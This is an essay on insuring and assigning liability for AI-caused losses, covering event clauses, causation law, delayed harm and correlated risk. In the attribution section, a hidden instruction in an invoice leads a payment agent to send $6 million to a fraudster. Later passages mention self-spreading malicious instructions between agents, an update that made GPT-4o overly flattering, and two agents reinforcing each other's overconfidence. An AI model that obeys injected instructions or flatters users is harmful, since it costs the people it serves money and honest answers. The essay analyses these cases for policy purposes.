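Trout and colleagues tentatively suggest that AI insurance contracts should name the factor that unites losses, instead of leaving courts to interpret "event". For example, a contract could specify whether losses from similar false answers count as one loss if they all trace back to one bad dataset. Here is a sample clause along those lines:

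> All losses caused by the same fault in the same release of an AI model are one event. Losses are caused by the same fault if one correction to the model, made before the first loss, would have prevented all of them.

This works well in the Update case if the provider made a single release. Correcting the model before it went live would have prevented all the losses, so they form one event of $1.2 billion. There is no need to consider where the businesses were or what anyone intended.

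The clause fails in the Hidden flaw case. The agents spend 14 months writing faulty programs before the first attack, so correcting the model just before the first loss would be too late to prevent any of the attacks. Changing "before the first loss" to "before the model's release" would fix this. But the developer might release four versions of the model during those 14 months, each with the same flaw. The clause would then create four events, averaging $625 million. Deleting "in the same release" would make them one event again, but it could also group losses from models released years apart.

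The clause also leaves out the Grid case if the agent has no fault and does exactly what an attacker told it. A second sentence could treat all losses from one attack as one event, even if several copies of the agent took part. For the Chatbot case, "one correction" is too simple, because a safeguard might prevent 40 of the 60 deaths, and lawyers could argue about whether the other 20 came from the same fault.

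Proving that two losses share a fault may also be difficult. Trout and colleagues warn that without proper technical logs, it is often impossible to tell whether a model's false answer or a customer's faulty setup caused a loss. The contract would therefore need to require customers to keep logs and specify what happens if they do not.

A simpler clause would group all losses from the same release, whatever the fault. Version numbers are easy to check, but this clause would combine unrelated faults. Suppose that, of the 500 claims in the first example, 300 come from one fault and 200 from another in the same release. Grouping by fault makes two events, of $120 million and $80 million, and the reinsurers pay $90 million for the first and $70 million for the second. Grouping by release makes one $200 million event, and they pay only $90 million. Whichever clause the insurer chooses, it should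 use the same wording in its customers' policies and its reinsurance, or it could face a mismatch like the one in *Axa v Field*.

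## Attributing a loss to an AI model

A trigger that mentions AI usually requires someone to show that a model caused the harm. That involves three separate questions: whether the model's output contributed to the loss, whether the loss would have happened anyway, and who should be held responsible for it.

Suppose a wholesaler uses an AI agent to pay its bills. The agent reads an invoice that contains a hidden instruction and sends $6 million to a fraudster. The model's output contributed to the loss, since the agent ordered the payment. But the wholesaler's clerks had paid a similar fake invoice by hand a month earlier, so it might have lost the money even without the agent. Several parties could also be responsible. The fraudster wrote the instruction, the developer trained a model that followed it, a software firm built the agent, and the wholesaler let the agent pay large sums without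 approval.

Investigators can use logs and experiments to establish what the model did and to get some evidence of what would have happened without it. Legislators, courts and the people who write contracts still have to choose who should pay, because that evidence doesn't determine the answer.

### "Materially contribute"

SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic only if a developer's work with a frontier model will "materially contribute" to the harm. The text in AGORA defines 12 terms, but not "materially contribute."

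The usual legal test of causation, the but-for test, is whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. It gives strange results when either of two causes would have been enough. The UK Supreme Court's *FCA v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd* (2021) gives the example of two fires that start independently, combine and burn down a property. If either fire would have destroyed it alone, the but-for test implies that neither was a cause.

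American courts handle such cases with the "substantial factor" test. California's standard jury instruction defines a substantial factor as one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm, and that was more than remote or trivial. Judges usually add that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it. The two tests therefore lead to the same result in most California cases and differ mainly over causes like the two fires.

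| What the model did | But-for cause? | Substantial factor? | "Materially contribute"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped an amateur make a nerve agent that he could not have made alone | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Blacked out a grid while an unrelated AI agent was doing the same, when either attack was enough | No | Yes | Probably |
| Saved an expert chemist a month on a weapon that he would have finished anyway | No | Probably not | Unclear |
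| Translated the chemist's shopping list | No | No | Probably not |

The expert chemist is the important case, since skilled attackers may use AI mainly to save time. "Contribute" is looser than "cause" or SB 1047's "materially enabling". In *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956), a steelworker had inhaled dust from two sources, only one of which was his employer's fault. The House of Lords held the employer liable for his lung disease because any contribution that was more than trivial was material. A California court would not have to follow that decision, but a developer would be unwise to assume that saving an expert time does not count as contributing.

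SB 53's exclusion for models combined with other software does not help, because it relies on the same undefined phrase.

### Weapons made with public information

SB 53's exclusion for public information is hard to apply when an attacker relies on many answers from a model. Suppose a man with basic laboratory training consults a chatbot for six months and then releases a pathogen that kills 80 people. Investigators recover 400 of the chatbot's answers, of which 390 restate textbooks and journal articles and ten explain why his experiments kept failing. The exclusion probably covers the 390, so lawyers would argue over whether the other ten materially contributed to the deaths.

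The developer would have a better defence if all 400 answers were public but scattered across hundreds of sources. Its lawyers could argue that the law excludes each answer, and therefore all 400. The state's lawyers could reply that the chatbot put the answers in order and explained them to a beginner, which no public source did. The state's reading seems better, because the law covers "expert-level assistance" and the exclusion mentions only "information".

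The exclusion depends on whether the information was available elsewhere, while the but-for test depends on whether this attacker would have succeeded without the model. Suppose that 2 in every 1,000 such amateurs would succeed with a library and a search engine, and 10 in every 1,000 with the chatbot as well:

share of successes due to the chatbot = (10 − 2) ÷ 10 = 80%

If a chatbot raises the success rate of attacks enough, any one successful attack probably would not have happened without it, even if every fact it provided was public. Developers can estimate the success rates with and without the chatbot before release by giving a harmless version of the task to two similar groups of people, only one of which can use it. A risk test based on the difference between these rates would hardly need an exclusion for public information.

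### One case among thousands

AI harm may have thousands of small causes, none of them enough to produce it alone. English judges faced this problem after COVID-19, when businesses claimed under policies that covered interruption following a case of disease within a set distance, typically 25 miles. The insurers argued that no local case had made any difference, because the government would have closed businesses nationwide anyway.

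In *The Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd and others* (2021), the UK Supreme Court rejected this argument and held that all the COVID-19 cases that had occurred by the date of a government measure were equal causes of that measure. According to the official summary, a business needed to show only one case by that date within the radius set by its policy.

The judges compared the situation to 20 people pushing a bus over a cliff when 13 or 14 would have been enough. No one person's push was necessary or sufficient, but it would be absurd to conclude that no one's actions destroyed the bus. The insurers' test would have led to a similar conclusion, because about 20 circles with a 25-mile radius would cover most of England, and an insurer could have said of each circle that the cases inside it made no difference.

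The insurer QBE proposed weighing all the cases inside the radius against all those outside it, but the court called this unworkable and unreasonable. The Court of Appeal later took an approach to causation similar to the first court's in *London International Exhibition Centre v Allianz* (2024). An article presented by Level 27 Chambers, a group of Australian barristers, argues that the two decisions take the law beyond strict but-for causation.

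Suppose 200,000 automated sell orders lead a stock exchange to halt trading for a day, and 300 of them come from agents running on one developer's model. A broker is insured against trading halts caused by that model. If the exchange reacted to all the orders together, the 300 could count as a cause of the halt, and the insurer could owe the broker's whole loss.

The same reasoning can also remove cover. The UK Supreme Court noted that when a loss has two effective causes, one insured and the other expressly excluded, the exclusion generally prevails. If a policy covers employees' mistakes but excludes AI, the insurer would usually not have to pay for a loss caused by both. Trout and colleagues report that standard wording for excluding generative AI from US general liability policies took effect in January 2026. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* counts only three of 55 AI threats as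 directly excluded by this wording, but warns that a literal reading of "arising out of" could exclude many more.

The judges stressed that fault is irrelevant to an insurance claim, which depends on the risks the insurer agreed to cover. A court deciding whether a developer was to blame would therefore not have to treat every tiny contribution as a cause. The decision is also little help in the Chatbot case, where nobody knows whether the chatbot contributed at all to a particular suicide. The judges only had to decide how small a contribution could count, because both sides accepted that COVID-19 cases had led to the restrictions.

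### Merck and NotPetya

In June 2017, malware called NotPetya reached the American drug company Merck through an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It infected about 10,000 of the company's machines within 90 seconds and eventually more than 40,000. Merck claimed $1.4 billion, according to *State sponsored cyber-attacks and insurance* (2026) by the law firm Simmons & Simmons. Its property insurers relied on an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action" by a government or its agents. Their consultant, Kroll, had concluded with high confidence that the attackers very likely worked for Russia.

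New Jersey's appeals court ruled for Merck in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023) without deciding who had launched the attack. It held that the exclusion required military action, and that an attack on a civilian company that sold accounting software to civilian customers did not qualify, even if a government was behind it. The ruling came almost six years after the attack, and the insurers later settled.

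The court also applied the usual American rule that a policyholder must prove that a loss falls within the policy's basic cover, and an insurer must prove that an exclusion applies. Under that rule, missing evidence about an AI model can defeat the policyholder's claim if it was needed to prove cover, or the insurer's defense if it was needed to prove an exclusion.

| Contract | Who must prove the AI's role? | Result if nobody can |
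|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy that excludes AI losses | The insurer | The insurer pays |
| Policy that covers only AI losses | The customer | The customer gets nothing |
| AI policy that excludes faults in another company's model | The customer must prove an AI failure, and the insurer must prove that the model was at fault | The insurer pays if the customer can show that some part of the AI system failed |

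The rule matters most when there are many small losses. An insurer facing 5,000 claims of $40,000 each would not spend $60,000 investigating each one to prove that an AI exclusion applied. It would probably pay, or reject the claims and hope that few customers sued.

### Lloyd's clauses on state attacks

Lloyd's, the London insurance market, tried to settle such questions in advance. Standalone cyber policies that began or renewed after 31 March 2023 had to exclude, at a minimum, state-backed attacks that significantly impair a state's ability to function or its security capabilities. They also had to set out a "robust basis" for attributing an attack to a state. The law firm Clifford Chance (2023) noted that some of the model clauses prepared for the market did not address attribution and therefore did not comply. Lloyd's later bulletin, *State backed cyber attack wordings* (2024), sorted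 the clauses in use into seven types and barred non-compliant clauses from new policies starting in July 2024.

Simmons & Simmons describe the new clauses as largely untested. It is unclear whether the attribution must come from a government, or how long a state must be impaired. Insurers usually have to show that a state backed the attack, which takes time, while customers need money immediately. An insurer may therefore pay for the emergency response and reserve the right to refuse the rest of the claim.

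An AI contract could copy the best part of this approach by setting the method of proof before any loss. For example, it could name the laboratory that will investigate and the logs the laboratory will use.

The threshold based on damage to a state would be a worse template for AI policies. It can leave one company's loss uninsured because of the damage the same attack did to others. If AI policies excluded only widespread model failures, the 400,000 businesses in the Update case could lose their cover because so many were affected.

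### Why the evidence is hard to get

In the wholesaler's case, the developer might have the model's inputs and outputs, the software firm might have a record of the agent's actions, and the wholesaler might have its approval settings, so no single firm could reconstruct how the payment happened. Trout and colleagues add that an instruction hidden on an outside web page may have changed or disappeared by the time anyone looks for it.

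Running the model again may not reproduce the mistake, because most AI products choose their words partly at random. If a model makes a particular error once in 1,000 attempts, an investigator who repeats the request 100 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it:

0.999^100 ≈ 0.90

The model may also have changed. In the Hidden flaw case, criminals exploit some programs years after AI agents wrote them, when the developer may have retired the models involved. An investigator would learn little about the old version by testing a newer one. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, which would help, but the investigator would also need the original instructions, safety filters and connected software.

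Even with a working copy, it can be hard to separate a bad model from a bad setup. Trout and colleagues suggest running the same requests on the model without the customer's software, then checking any data used to retrain it, the documents it retrieved and the customer's standing instructions. Suppose an investigator repeats one task 10,000 times in each of three arrangements:

| Arrangement | Errors in 10,000 attempts |
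|---|---|
| The model in the customer's setup | 200 |
| The same model alone | 20 |
| A rival model in the customer's setup | 30 |

Removing the customer's setup prevents 90% of the errors, and replacing the model prevents 85%. The figures total more than 100% because most of the errors occur only when the faulty model is combined with the faulty setup. An exclusion for losses "caused by" the model would need to specify which of these comparisons determines causation.

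To limit accumulation, Trout and colleagues recommend excluding losses caused by faults in a model that another company supplies. They warn that this exclusion is "effectively unenforceable" unless insurers require customers to keep the necessary logs. Few claims would be large enough to justify a full investigation. Examining a model's internal workings is unlikely to provide the missing evidence soon, they say, because researchers disagree about how reliable the methods are and developers would have to reveal trade secrets.

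### Market-share liability

Courts and legislators have imposed liability without proof of who caused a particular loss. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women whose mothers had taken the drug DES during pregnancy could not tell which company had made the pills. California's Supreme Court let them sue companies that together held a substantial share of the market. Each company would owe damages in proportion to its market share unless it proved that it could not have made the pills.

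Market-share liability could work in the Hidden flaw case if several companies' coding agents wrote the same flaw and nobody knew which agent had written which program. But DES pills were all made to the same formula, whereas one company's agent might produce the flaw ten times as often as another's.

Allocating liability by market share also weakens the incentive to be careful. Suppose five developers with equal market shares each cause $200 million of loss, so each pays a fifth of the $1 billion total. If one spends money on safety and halves the loss from its own agent, the total falls to $900 million and its payment falls from $200 million to $180 million. It saves $20 million by preventing $100 million of harm. A court could restore the incentive by allocating liability in proportion to each company's market share multiplied by its agent's measured rate of flaws. If the careful developer's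 rate were half that of the others, it would owe a ninth of $900 million, or $100 million.

*Sindell* would not help the plaintiffs in the Chatbot case, because the women in *Sindell* still had to prove that DES had caused their illness. Suppose, as before, that 260 high-risk users die in a year and 200 of them would have died without chatbots. The chance that a chatbot caused any one of these deaths is about 60 ÷ 260, or 23%. Courts ordinarily require a probability of more than 50%, so the developers would owe nothing.

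A court could instead award every family 23% of full damages. The developers would pay the correct total and have the right incentive to prevent deaths, but 200 families would receive money for deaths that the chatbots had not caused, and the other 60 would receive too little. American courts have rarely awarded damages this way outside medical cases where a doctor's mistake reduced a patient's chance of recovery.

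### Presumptions

A legislature can also let courts presume that a product caused the harm unless its maker proves otherwise. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive lets courts do this if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a causal link is likely. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers software, but only individuals can claim compensation, so it would not help the businesses in the Update case.

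Presuming that a firm's model caused a loss when the firm failed to keep logs would give firms a good reason to keep them. The penalty for missing logs must be at least as severe as the liability the logs might establish, or a firm with damaging logs would benefit from destroying them. Under a broad presumption, however, a developer that expects to pay for accidents whatever its model did gains less from making the model safer. It may also withdraw from hospitals and other places where people often come to harm.

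### Channelling liability to one party

Channelling makes one party legally responsible for an accident, no matter who was at fault, as nuclear law does with plant operators. Victims know whom to sue, and insurers do not all have to cover the same accident. Trout and colleagues say exclusive liability can make AI risks easier to insure.

If legislators made the developer pay victims, the wholesaler could let its agent pay any invoice without approval and leave the developer to cover the claims. If they made the wholesaler pay, the developer would have less reason to fix a model that follows hidden instructions. A right of recovery would reduce this problem by letting the developer pay the victims first and then reclaim the money from a business that had switched off a required safeguard. The developer and the business would still have to argue over what caused the loss, but the victims would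 not have to wait for the result.

Channelling liability to developers would also work poorly for models that anyone can download. The developer could not monitor how people used their copies or switch those copies off, and it might be a foreign company with no assets that a court could reach.

### Index triggers

Reti and Weil discuss an index trigger based on losses across the whole industry. It removes the need to decide which developer was at fault, but someone must still decide which losses to include. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* notes that AI can be the cause of a loss, the tool someone used, the product that failed or part of the background. Including only losses that AI caused brings back most of the problems of proof, while including all cyber losses would make the bond pay for disasters unrelated to AI.

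A fund could pay victims as soon as the index trigger was met and take over their legal claims. In the Grid case, the families and businesses would receive money before investigators had finished, and the fund could later sue the developer if its model turned out to be at fault. The prospect of being sued would preserve each developer's incentive to be careful, which sharing the cost would otherwise weaken. The fund would need a legal right to the developer's logs from the first day, because they might no longer exist by the time it sued.

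## Delayed and gradual harm

Even when investigators can prove that a model caused a loss, they may not know which year to assign it to. Most insurance policies and bonds cover harm from a fixed period. That limit is easy to apply to a storm, but a man who inhaled asbestos at work in 1965 might fall ill in 2005, and his employer may have had ten insurers in between.

### Five dates

A delayed loss can have at least five dates. In the Hidden flaw case, they would be:

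- the act, when an agent writes the faulty code;
- the exposure, when a company starts using the program;
- the injury, when criminals break in;
- the discovery, when the company notices;
- the claim, when the company demands compensation from its supplier.

An occurrence policy covers injury or damage that happens during the policy year, even if the claim arrives decades later. A claims-made policy covers claims brought against the policyholder during the policy year, usually only if the act behind the claim came after a stated "retroactive date". If a break-in happens in 2028 and the victim sues a supplier in 2030, the supplier's 2028 policy pays if its coverage is occurrence-based, and its 2030 policy pays if its coverage is claims-made.

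Occurrence cover is safer for the buyer, because an old policy still protects a company that has since changed insurers or stopped buying insurance. Insurers take less risk with claims-made cover, because they know about most of their claims soon after the policy year ends. But the buyer has to keep renewing to stay covered, and an insurer that expects claims can refuse to renew.

### When does a slow disease happen?

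Asbestos claims severely tested occurrence policies. Keene Corporation made insulation containing asbestos from 1948 to 1972, and by 1981 it faced more than 6,000 lawsuits. Its policies covered "bodily injury" during the policy period but did not specify when a disease that takes decades to develop counts as an injury. Keene had bought cover from four insurers between 1961 and 1980, and they disagreed about who owed what.

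Under the exposure theory, claims are paid by the insurers that provided cover while the victim was inhaling asbestos fibres, whereas under the manifestation theory they are paid by the insurer providing cover when the disease appears. Three of Keene's insurers argued for the manifestation theory, including the two whose cover had ended earliest, in 1968 and 1971. It would have spared those two most of the claims.

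In *Keene Corporation v. Insurance Company of North America* (1981), the D.C. Circuit found both the exposure and manifestation theories too narrow. Exposure alone would have left Keene without cover for people who inhaled its fibres before it bought insurance. Manifestation alone would have let insurers stop selling cover once they knew that thousands of people would fall ill, and insurers did largely stop from about 1976. The court therefore adopted a continuous trigger, which made every insurer that covered Keene between the first exposure and the appearance of the disease liable.

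Each of those insurers owed Keene the full amount, and Keene could choose which one to collect from. It could not combine the limits of several policies for one victim. The insurer that paid could then recover shares from the others. Judge Patricia Wald would have made Keene pay a share for the years when it had no insurance.

Another federal appeals court took a view closer to Wald's in 1995. According to LexPlug's *Stonewall Insurance v. Asbestos Claims Management Corp*, the court divided the cost by time and charged the company for years when it had chosen to go uninsured, but not for years when nobody would sell it cover. Courts also applied the continuous trigger to pollution, according to Law Journal Newsletters (2015), which cites rulings from California and New Jersey.

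### One loss, five results

Suppose a worker inhales dust in years 1 to 4, doctors diagnose his disease in year 9, and he sues his employer in year 10 and wins $1 million. Insurer A covered the employer in years 1 to 3, B in years 4 to 6, nobody in years 7 and 8, C in year 9 and D in year 10. In each row, all the policies follow the same rule.

| Rule | A | B | Employer | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
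| Exposure, divided by time | $750,000 | $250,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Manifestation | $0 | $0 | $0 | $1 million | $0 |
| Continuous, as in *Keene* | $333,000 | $333,000 | $0 | $333,000 | $0 |
| Continuous, as in *Stonewall* | $300,000 | $300,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Claims-made | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $1 million |

The *Keene* row assumes that the insurers end up splitting the cost equally. The *Stonewall* row spreads the cost over all ten years, because that court counted policies up to the date of the claim. If no insurer had been willing to sell cover to the employer in years 7 and 8, the insurers would also have paid the employer's $200,000.

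Small changes in the facts can change how much the employer recovers. If doctors had diagnosed the disease in year 8, the manifestation rule would have left the employer to pay the whole $1 million. If A had gone bankrupt, the employer could still have collected everything from B or C under *Keene*, but under *Stonewall* it would probably have lost A's $300,000.

### The British answer

British courts faced the same question over mesothelioma, a cancer that can appear more than 40 years after exposure to asbestos. Most employers' policies covered disease "caused" during the policy year, but The Lawyer (2012) reported that a significant proportion used "sustained" instead. Insurers argued that a worker sustains a disease only when it develops.

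In the *Employers' Liability Insurance "Trigger" Litigation* (2012), the UK Supreme Court held that, for the purposes of employers' liability policies, a worker sustains cancer when the exposure that causes it takes place. The insurers argued that the worker sustains it when the disease develops. On that reading, an employer that discovered its past negligence would have had to disclose it at renewal, and the insurer could then have refused to renew before anyone fell ill. Lord Phillips dissented on a separate point, because nobody can prove which year's exposure caused the cancer.

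The ruling did not cover public liability insurance, which covers harm to people other than employees. In a 2006 case about that kind of policy, the Court of Appeal had dated the injury to a much later stage of the disease. Mondaq's *Employers' Liability Policy Trigger Litigation* explains that doctors used to place the first malignant changes about ten years before symptoms, and that many experts now say five. Suppose a factory's dust reached both an employee and a neighbour in 1965, and both had symptoms in 2005. The employee's claim would go to the factory's 1965 insurer, while the neighbour's would go to its insurer from about 1995 on the old medical evidence, or from about 2000 on the new.

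### Lloyd's

Asbestos claims helped bring the Lloyd's market close to collapse. Wealthy individuals known as Names backed its policies and were liable for losses with everything they owned. Each group of Names formed for one year. After three years, it normally closed its accounts by paying a later year's group to take over any remaining claims.

This worked as long as somebody could estimate the remaining claims. But American occurrence policies that Lloyd's had sold decades earlier kept producing new asbestos and pollution claims, and people who joined Lloyd's in the 1970s and 1980s became liable for them. Lloyd's lost about £8 billion on its business from 1988 to 1992, partly from these claims and partly from storms and other disasters. In 1996 it moved its old liabilities into a separate company, Equitas.

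Long occurrence cover protected victims, but at the expense of investors who had never agreed to the original risks and could not have priced them. Insurers have since relied more on contract terms that limit how long they stay exposed.

### Hours clauses

Reinsurance contracts for natural catastrophes often limit one event to a set number of hours. William reproduces a London market model clause that allows 72 hours for a windstorm or earthquake and 168 hours for a river flood or any peril the clause does not list. The insurer chooses when the period starts, though not before its first recorded loss. The insurer can also divide a longer catastrophe into several periods if they do not overlap.

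Suppose a storm costs an insurer $20 million a day for six days, and its reinsurer pays the part of each event above $50 million. Without an hours clause, the insurer would recover $70 million of its $120 million loss. A clause limiting each event to 72 hours would split the storm into two $60 million events, and the insurer would recover $10 million for each, or $20 million in total. The clause would shift $50 million of the loss from the reinsurer to the insurer, but homeowners would still be paid.

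An hours clause sets a fixed time limit, so the parties do not have to argue about when a storm ended. But as William points out, the clause does not define "one catastrophe", and it can be hard to tell whether a particular loss fell within the limit.

COVID-19 also raised the question of whether the time limit applies to the catastrophe or to the losses that follow from it. Covéa had insured nurseries that were closed from 20 March 2020 until July. It sought about £69.3 million from its reinsurers, according to Casemine, under a contract that covered losses above £10 million and had a 168-hour limit. The reinsurers wanted to count only the first week of lost income. 4 Pump Court's *Property catastrophe excess of loss reinsurance* (2024) explains that the Court of Appeal held that each nursery's loss occurred when the closure first affected it, so all the income it lost afterwards counted.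 In a related case, CMS's *High Court rules in favour of reinsureds seeking recovery* reports that arbitrators had counted only 168 hours of losses, which left the insurer Markel with nothing until a judge found that they had made a legal error.

The Update case lasts nine days, or 216 hours. Under the Court of Appeal's reasoning, a business that first suffered from the faulty model on the second day could count its whole loss, including costs that arose weeks later. If the insurer started the first period on the first day, the loss of a business that first suffered on the ninth day would fall into a second period.

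### Batch clauses, cut-offs and extensions

A batch clause treats all claims from one defective batch of a product as a single claim, usually dated to the first of them. Suppose one contaminated batch of medicine leads 500 people to claim $100,000 each over three years. The maker's policy has a deductible of $250,000 per claim and a limit of $20 million. Each claim is below the deductible, so the insurer would pay nothing without the clause. The clause combines them into one $50 million claim, and the insurer pays the full $20 million limit.

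The clause also prevents the insurer from avoiding the later claims by refusing to renew. But the maker must pay the other $30 million itself, and if it goes bankrupt, the people who claim last may get nothing. The maker could also lose its cover altogether if the first claim came before the policy began, because the clause would give all the later claims that same date.

A reporting cut-off sets a final date for telling the insurer about a loss. Some reinsurance contracts have a sunset clause, which excludes losses that the insurer reports more than, say, seven years after the contract ends. This lets the reinsurer close its books, but the insurer may still owe its own customers under occurrence policies. A claims-made policy ends more abruptly, though the buyer can often pay for extra reporting time. Many claims-made policies also let the buyer report a known problem before the policy year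 ends, so that later claims arising from it are covered. This helps an AI developer only if it has found the flaw in its model by then.

Laws also set time limits on liability. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive generally ends a maker's liability ten years after the product goes on the market. It allows 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear, but not for damaged data.

Catastrophe bonds use extension periods to allow for losses that are still being counted when the bond matures. If an earthquake strikes a month before a three-year bond matures, the sponsor can often keep the investors' money for another two or three years while adjusters work out the loss. The extension covers later increases in the loss from that earthquake, but not losses from a new one. Investors usually earn less during the extension, and the sponsor bears any loss that emerges after it ends.

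### The Hidden flaw case

Suppose the agents write the faulty code from January 2027 to February 2028, and the criminals carry out their 5,000 attacks from March 2028 to February 2031. The losses are $400 million in the first year of attacks, $1.3 billion in the second and $800 million in the third. In the worst week, 120 attacks cost $60 million.

The table shows how much of the $2.5 billion falls within each period, assuming no policy limits and one contract covering all the victims' losses. It does not address whether unrelated attacks can form one event. The one-year policies start on 1 March.

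| Time limit | Loss counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 168 hours, starting at the worst moment | $60 million | 2% |
| One-year policy for 2027–28, counting attacks | $0 | 0% |
| One-year policy for 2029–30, counting attacks | $1.3 billion | 52% |
| One-year policy with a batch clause, in the year of the first claim | $2.5 billion | 100% |
| Three-year bond from January 2027, counting attacks | About $1.5 billion | 59% |
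| Statute with no stated window | $2.5 billion | 100% |

A 168-hour window is almost useless here. The insurer could divide the three years into about 156 consecutive windows, but the loss in each would average only $16 million and would have to exceed the deductible on its own.

Under the one-year policy, anywhere from none to all of the harm could count, depending on which date matters. An insurer that provided cover in the year when the agents wrote most of the code would say that no injury happened until the criminals broke in. The company seeking cover could answer that the flaw was already in its programs, like an asbestos fibre in a lung. The insurer has the better argument. The *Keene* court treated exposure as part of the injury because it had started a disease process, whereas a flawed program works normally until somebody attacks it. The continuous trigger fits better when criminals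 break in and steal data for months before anyone notices.

Renewal is a greater danger. If researchers published the flaw in February 2029 and every insurer excluded it from 1 March, policies that count attacks by date would leave the remaining $2.1 billion of losses uninsured. The judges in *Keene* and the British case could prevent this kind of gap because the harmful exposure had taken place while the old policies were in force, whereas most of these break-ins would happen after the exclusion began. A batch clause would protect the victims better, as long as the first year's limit were large enough.

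The three-year bond does not cover the last 14 months of attacks. An extension period would not cover them if the contract treated each attack as a new event, but it might if the contract defined the event as the flaw.

California's SB 53 sets no time limit on how harm accumulates, so it would not exclude any of the loss for building up slowly. On these figures, the total would pass $1 billion in August 2029, more than two and a half years after the agents wrote the first faulty code. The case would still not qualify, because the agents' conduct is not on the law's list of model conduct and the loss probably did not come from a single incident. The single-incident requirement also limits slow harm, as a time limit would. Without it, the 60 deaths a year in the Chatbot case would pass the threshold of 50 in about ten months, and a product that killed one person a year would pass it after 51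 years.

### Will AI harm have a long tail?

Insurers call claims that arrive long after the policy year a long tail. Trout and colleagues argue that AI may have a shorter tail than asbestos, because developers rebuild large parts of the technology every few months and hidden faults disappear with the old versions. For example, about a week after releasing an update that made its GPT-4o model overly flattering, OpenAI withdrew it. Trout and colleagues estimate that developers of AI agents can build a product, release it and learn from its use in about eight months, compared with about ten years for cars.

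This is a good argument about harm that a model does while it is running, but a weaker one about harm from what the model leaves behind. Replacing a coding agent does not repair the programs it has already written, just as closing an asbestos factory did not remove the fibres from anyone's lungs. Companies can patch programs, though, so how long the harm continues depends on how quickly they do so. If they fix or retire 10% of the remaining faulty programs each month, 28% are left after a year and 2% after three years. At 2% a month, 78% are left after a year and 48% after three.

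Trout and colleagues' own report contains evidence that some flaws last much longer. Anthropic's Mythos models found weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser that had survived decades of expert review. The same ability should help defenders find and fix flaws in AI-written code, but only if they use it before criminals do. Silent errors could also last a long time, since people don't patch errors they haven't noticed.

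Sellers (2026), in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, describes a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which businesses that use AI rather than develop it barely appear. The claims record is too short to show whether these businesses suffer few serious losses or their losses have not yet surfaced.

Patching also does nothing about legal delay. Part of the cost of asbestos arose because judges decided what old policies meant long after insurers had priced them. Trout and colleagues note that unexpected changes in legal doctrine helped bring the US liability insurance market close to collapse in the 1980s. Something similar could happen with AI. Evan Greenberg, who runs the insurer Chubb, said in October 2026 that insurers had not yet considered AI liability when underwriting casualty insurance, which covers injury and liability claims. He expected exclusions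 and separate AI policies to follow (Hemenway 2026, *Chubb CEO Greenberg*). New exclusions will not change the occurrence policies that insurers have already sold. If a chatbot injured someone in 2026, the insurer could still have to pay under that year's policy in the 2030s, long after the developer had retired the model.

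## Losses spread across many deployments

An insurer whose customers all rely on the same AI model can face claims from all of them at once, and selling more policies barely reduces that risk. Tests that consider only a single incident also work poorly for losses spread across many deployments. The main alternative is to add up a whole year's losses, but then ordinary mistakes might together count as a catastrophe.

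### Why correlation defeats pooling

Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 identical policies, each with a 1% chance of a claim this year. It expects 100 claims. How far the real number strays from 100 depends on the correlation r between any two policies. The correlation is 0 if one customer's claim makes another's no more likely, and 1 if the two always claim together. For n policies that each have a claim chance of p:

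variance of the number of claims = n p (1 − p) [1 + (n − 1) r]

The first part, n p (1 − p), is the variance for independent policies. The part in square brackets accounts for the fact that each policy can move together with 9,999 others, which is why a tiny correlation has a large effect. With r = 0.05:

99 × (1 + 9,999 × 0.05) ≈ 49,600

standard deviation = √49,600 ≈ 223 claims

| Correlation | Expected claims | Standard deviation |
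|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 100 | 33 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 100 | 223 |

Insurers normally reduce their risk by selling more policies. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (Gomes, 2026) applies insurance mathematics to AI subscriptions. It notes that relative variation shrinks with the square root of the number of customers only if the customers are independent. With a million independent policies, the standard deviation would be 1% of expected claims. With a correlation of 0.05 between policies, it would be about 220%, almost the same as for 10,000 policies with the same correlation.

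A correlation of 0.05 could arise from a shared fault that strikes one year in 100. The insurer would have about 78 claims a year in the other 99 years and about 2,300 in the bad year. If each claim costs $100,000 and each customer pays a premium of $1,500, the insurer collects $15 million a year and usually pays out less than $8 million, but in the bad year it owes $231 million. The business would look very profitable until then, and it would have an 82% chance of going 20 years without a bad year.

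To survive the bad year, the insurer needs about $216 million on top of its premiums. If investors want 8% a year for risking that money, each policy costs roughly $1,700 more, which more than doubles the premium. A large insurer could spread some of this cost by using the same capital to back hurricane and car insurance. Even so, *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* concludes that a premium covering the largest correlated loss would be more than customers would plausibly pay.

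Nobody knows the right value of r for AI. Gomes argues that modellers can estimate it only from data on cloud outages, software supply-chain failures and botched model releases.

### What could link the losses

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google dominate foundation-model deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. Amazon, Microsoft and Google supply about 60% of the cloud computing that AI agents run on. Trout and colleagues describe several ways losses could become linked, and a single-incident test suits some better than others.

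| Link | Example | Does a single-incident test fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Shared fault | A provider releases a faulty model | Usually, if there was one release |
| Shared vulnerability | Criminals use one trick against many companies' agents | Poorly, if the criminals are unrelated |
| Interacting agents | Trading agents react to each other's sales and prices collapse | Perhaps, though the start may be hard to find |
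| Change in the law | A court makes businesses liable for their agents' promises | No, because many separate losses become more expensive |

The evidence for these links is uneven. Shared faults have already occurred, but providers have fixed them quickly. Researchers have demonstrated malicious instructions that copy themselves from agent to agent, but no such attack has yet caused a major loss. Researchers also found a flaw that exposed customer data and affected every agent built on Salesforce's Agentforce product.

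Failures that arise when agents interact are the least understood. In one experiment, two agents received the same scam and each correctly judged it to be fake. They then took each other's agreement as confirmation instead of checking, which left them overconfident about the system's safety. Trout and colleagues expect that no more than 50 people worldwide study such failures full-time.

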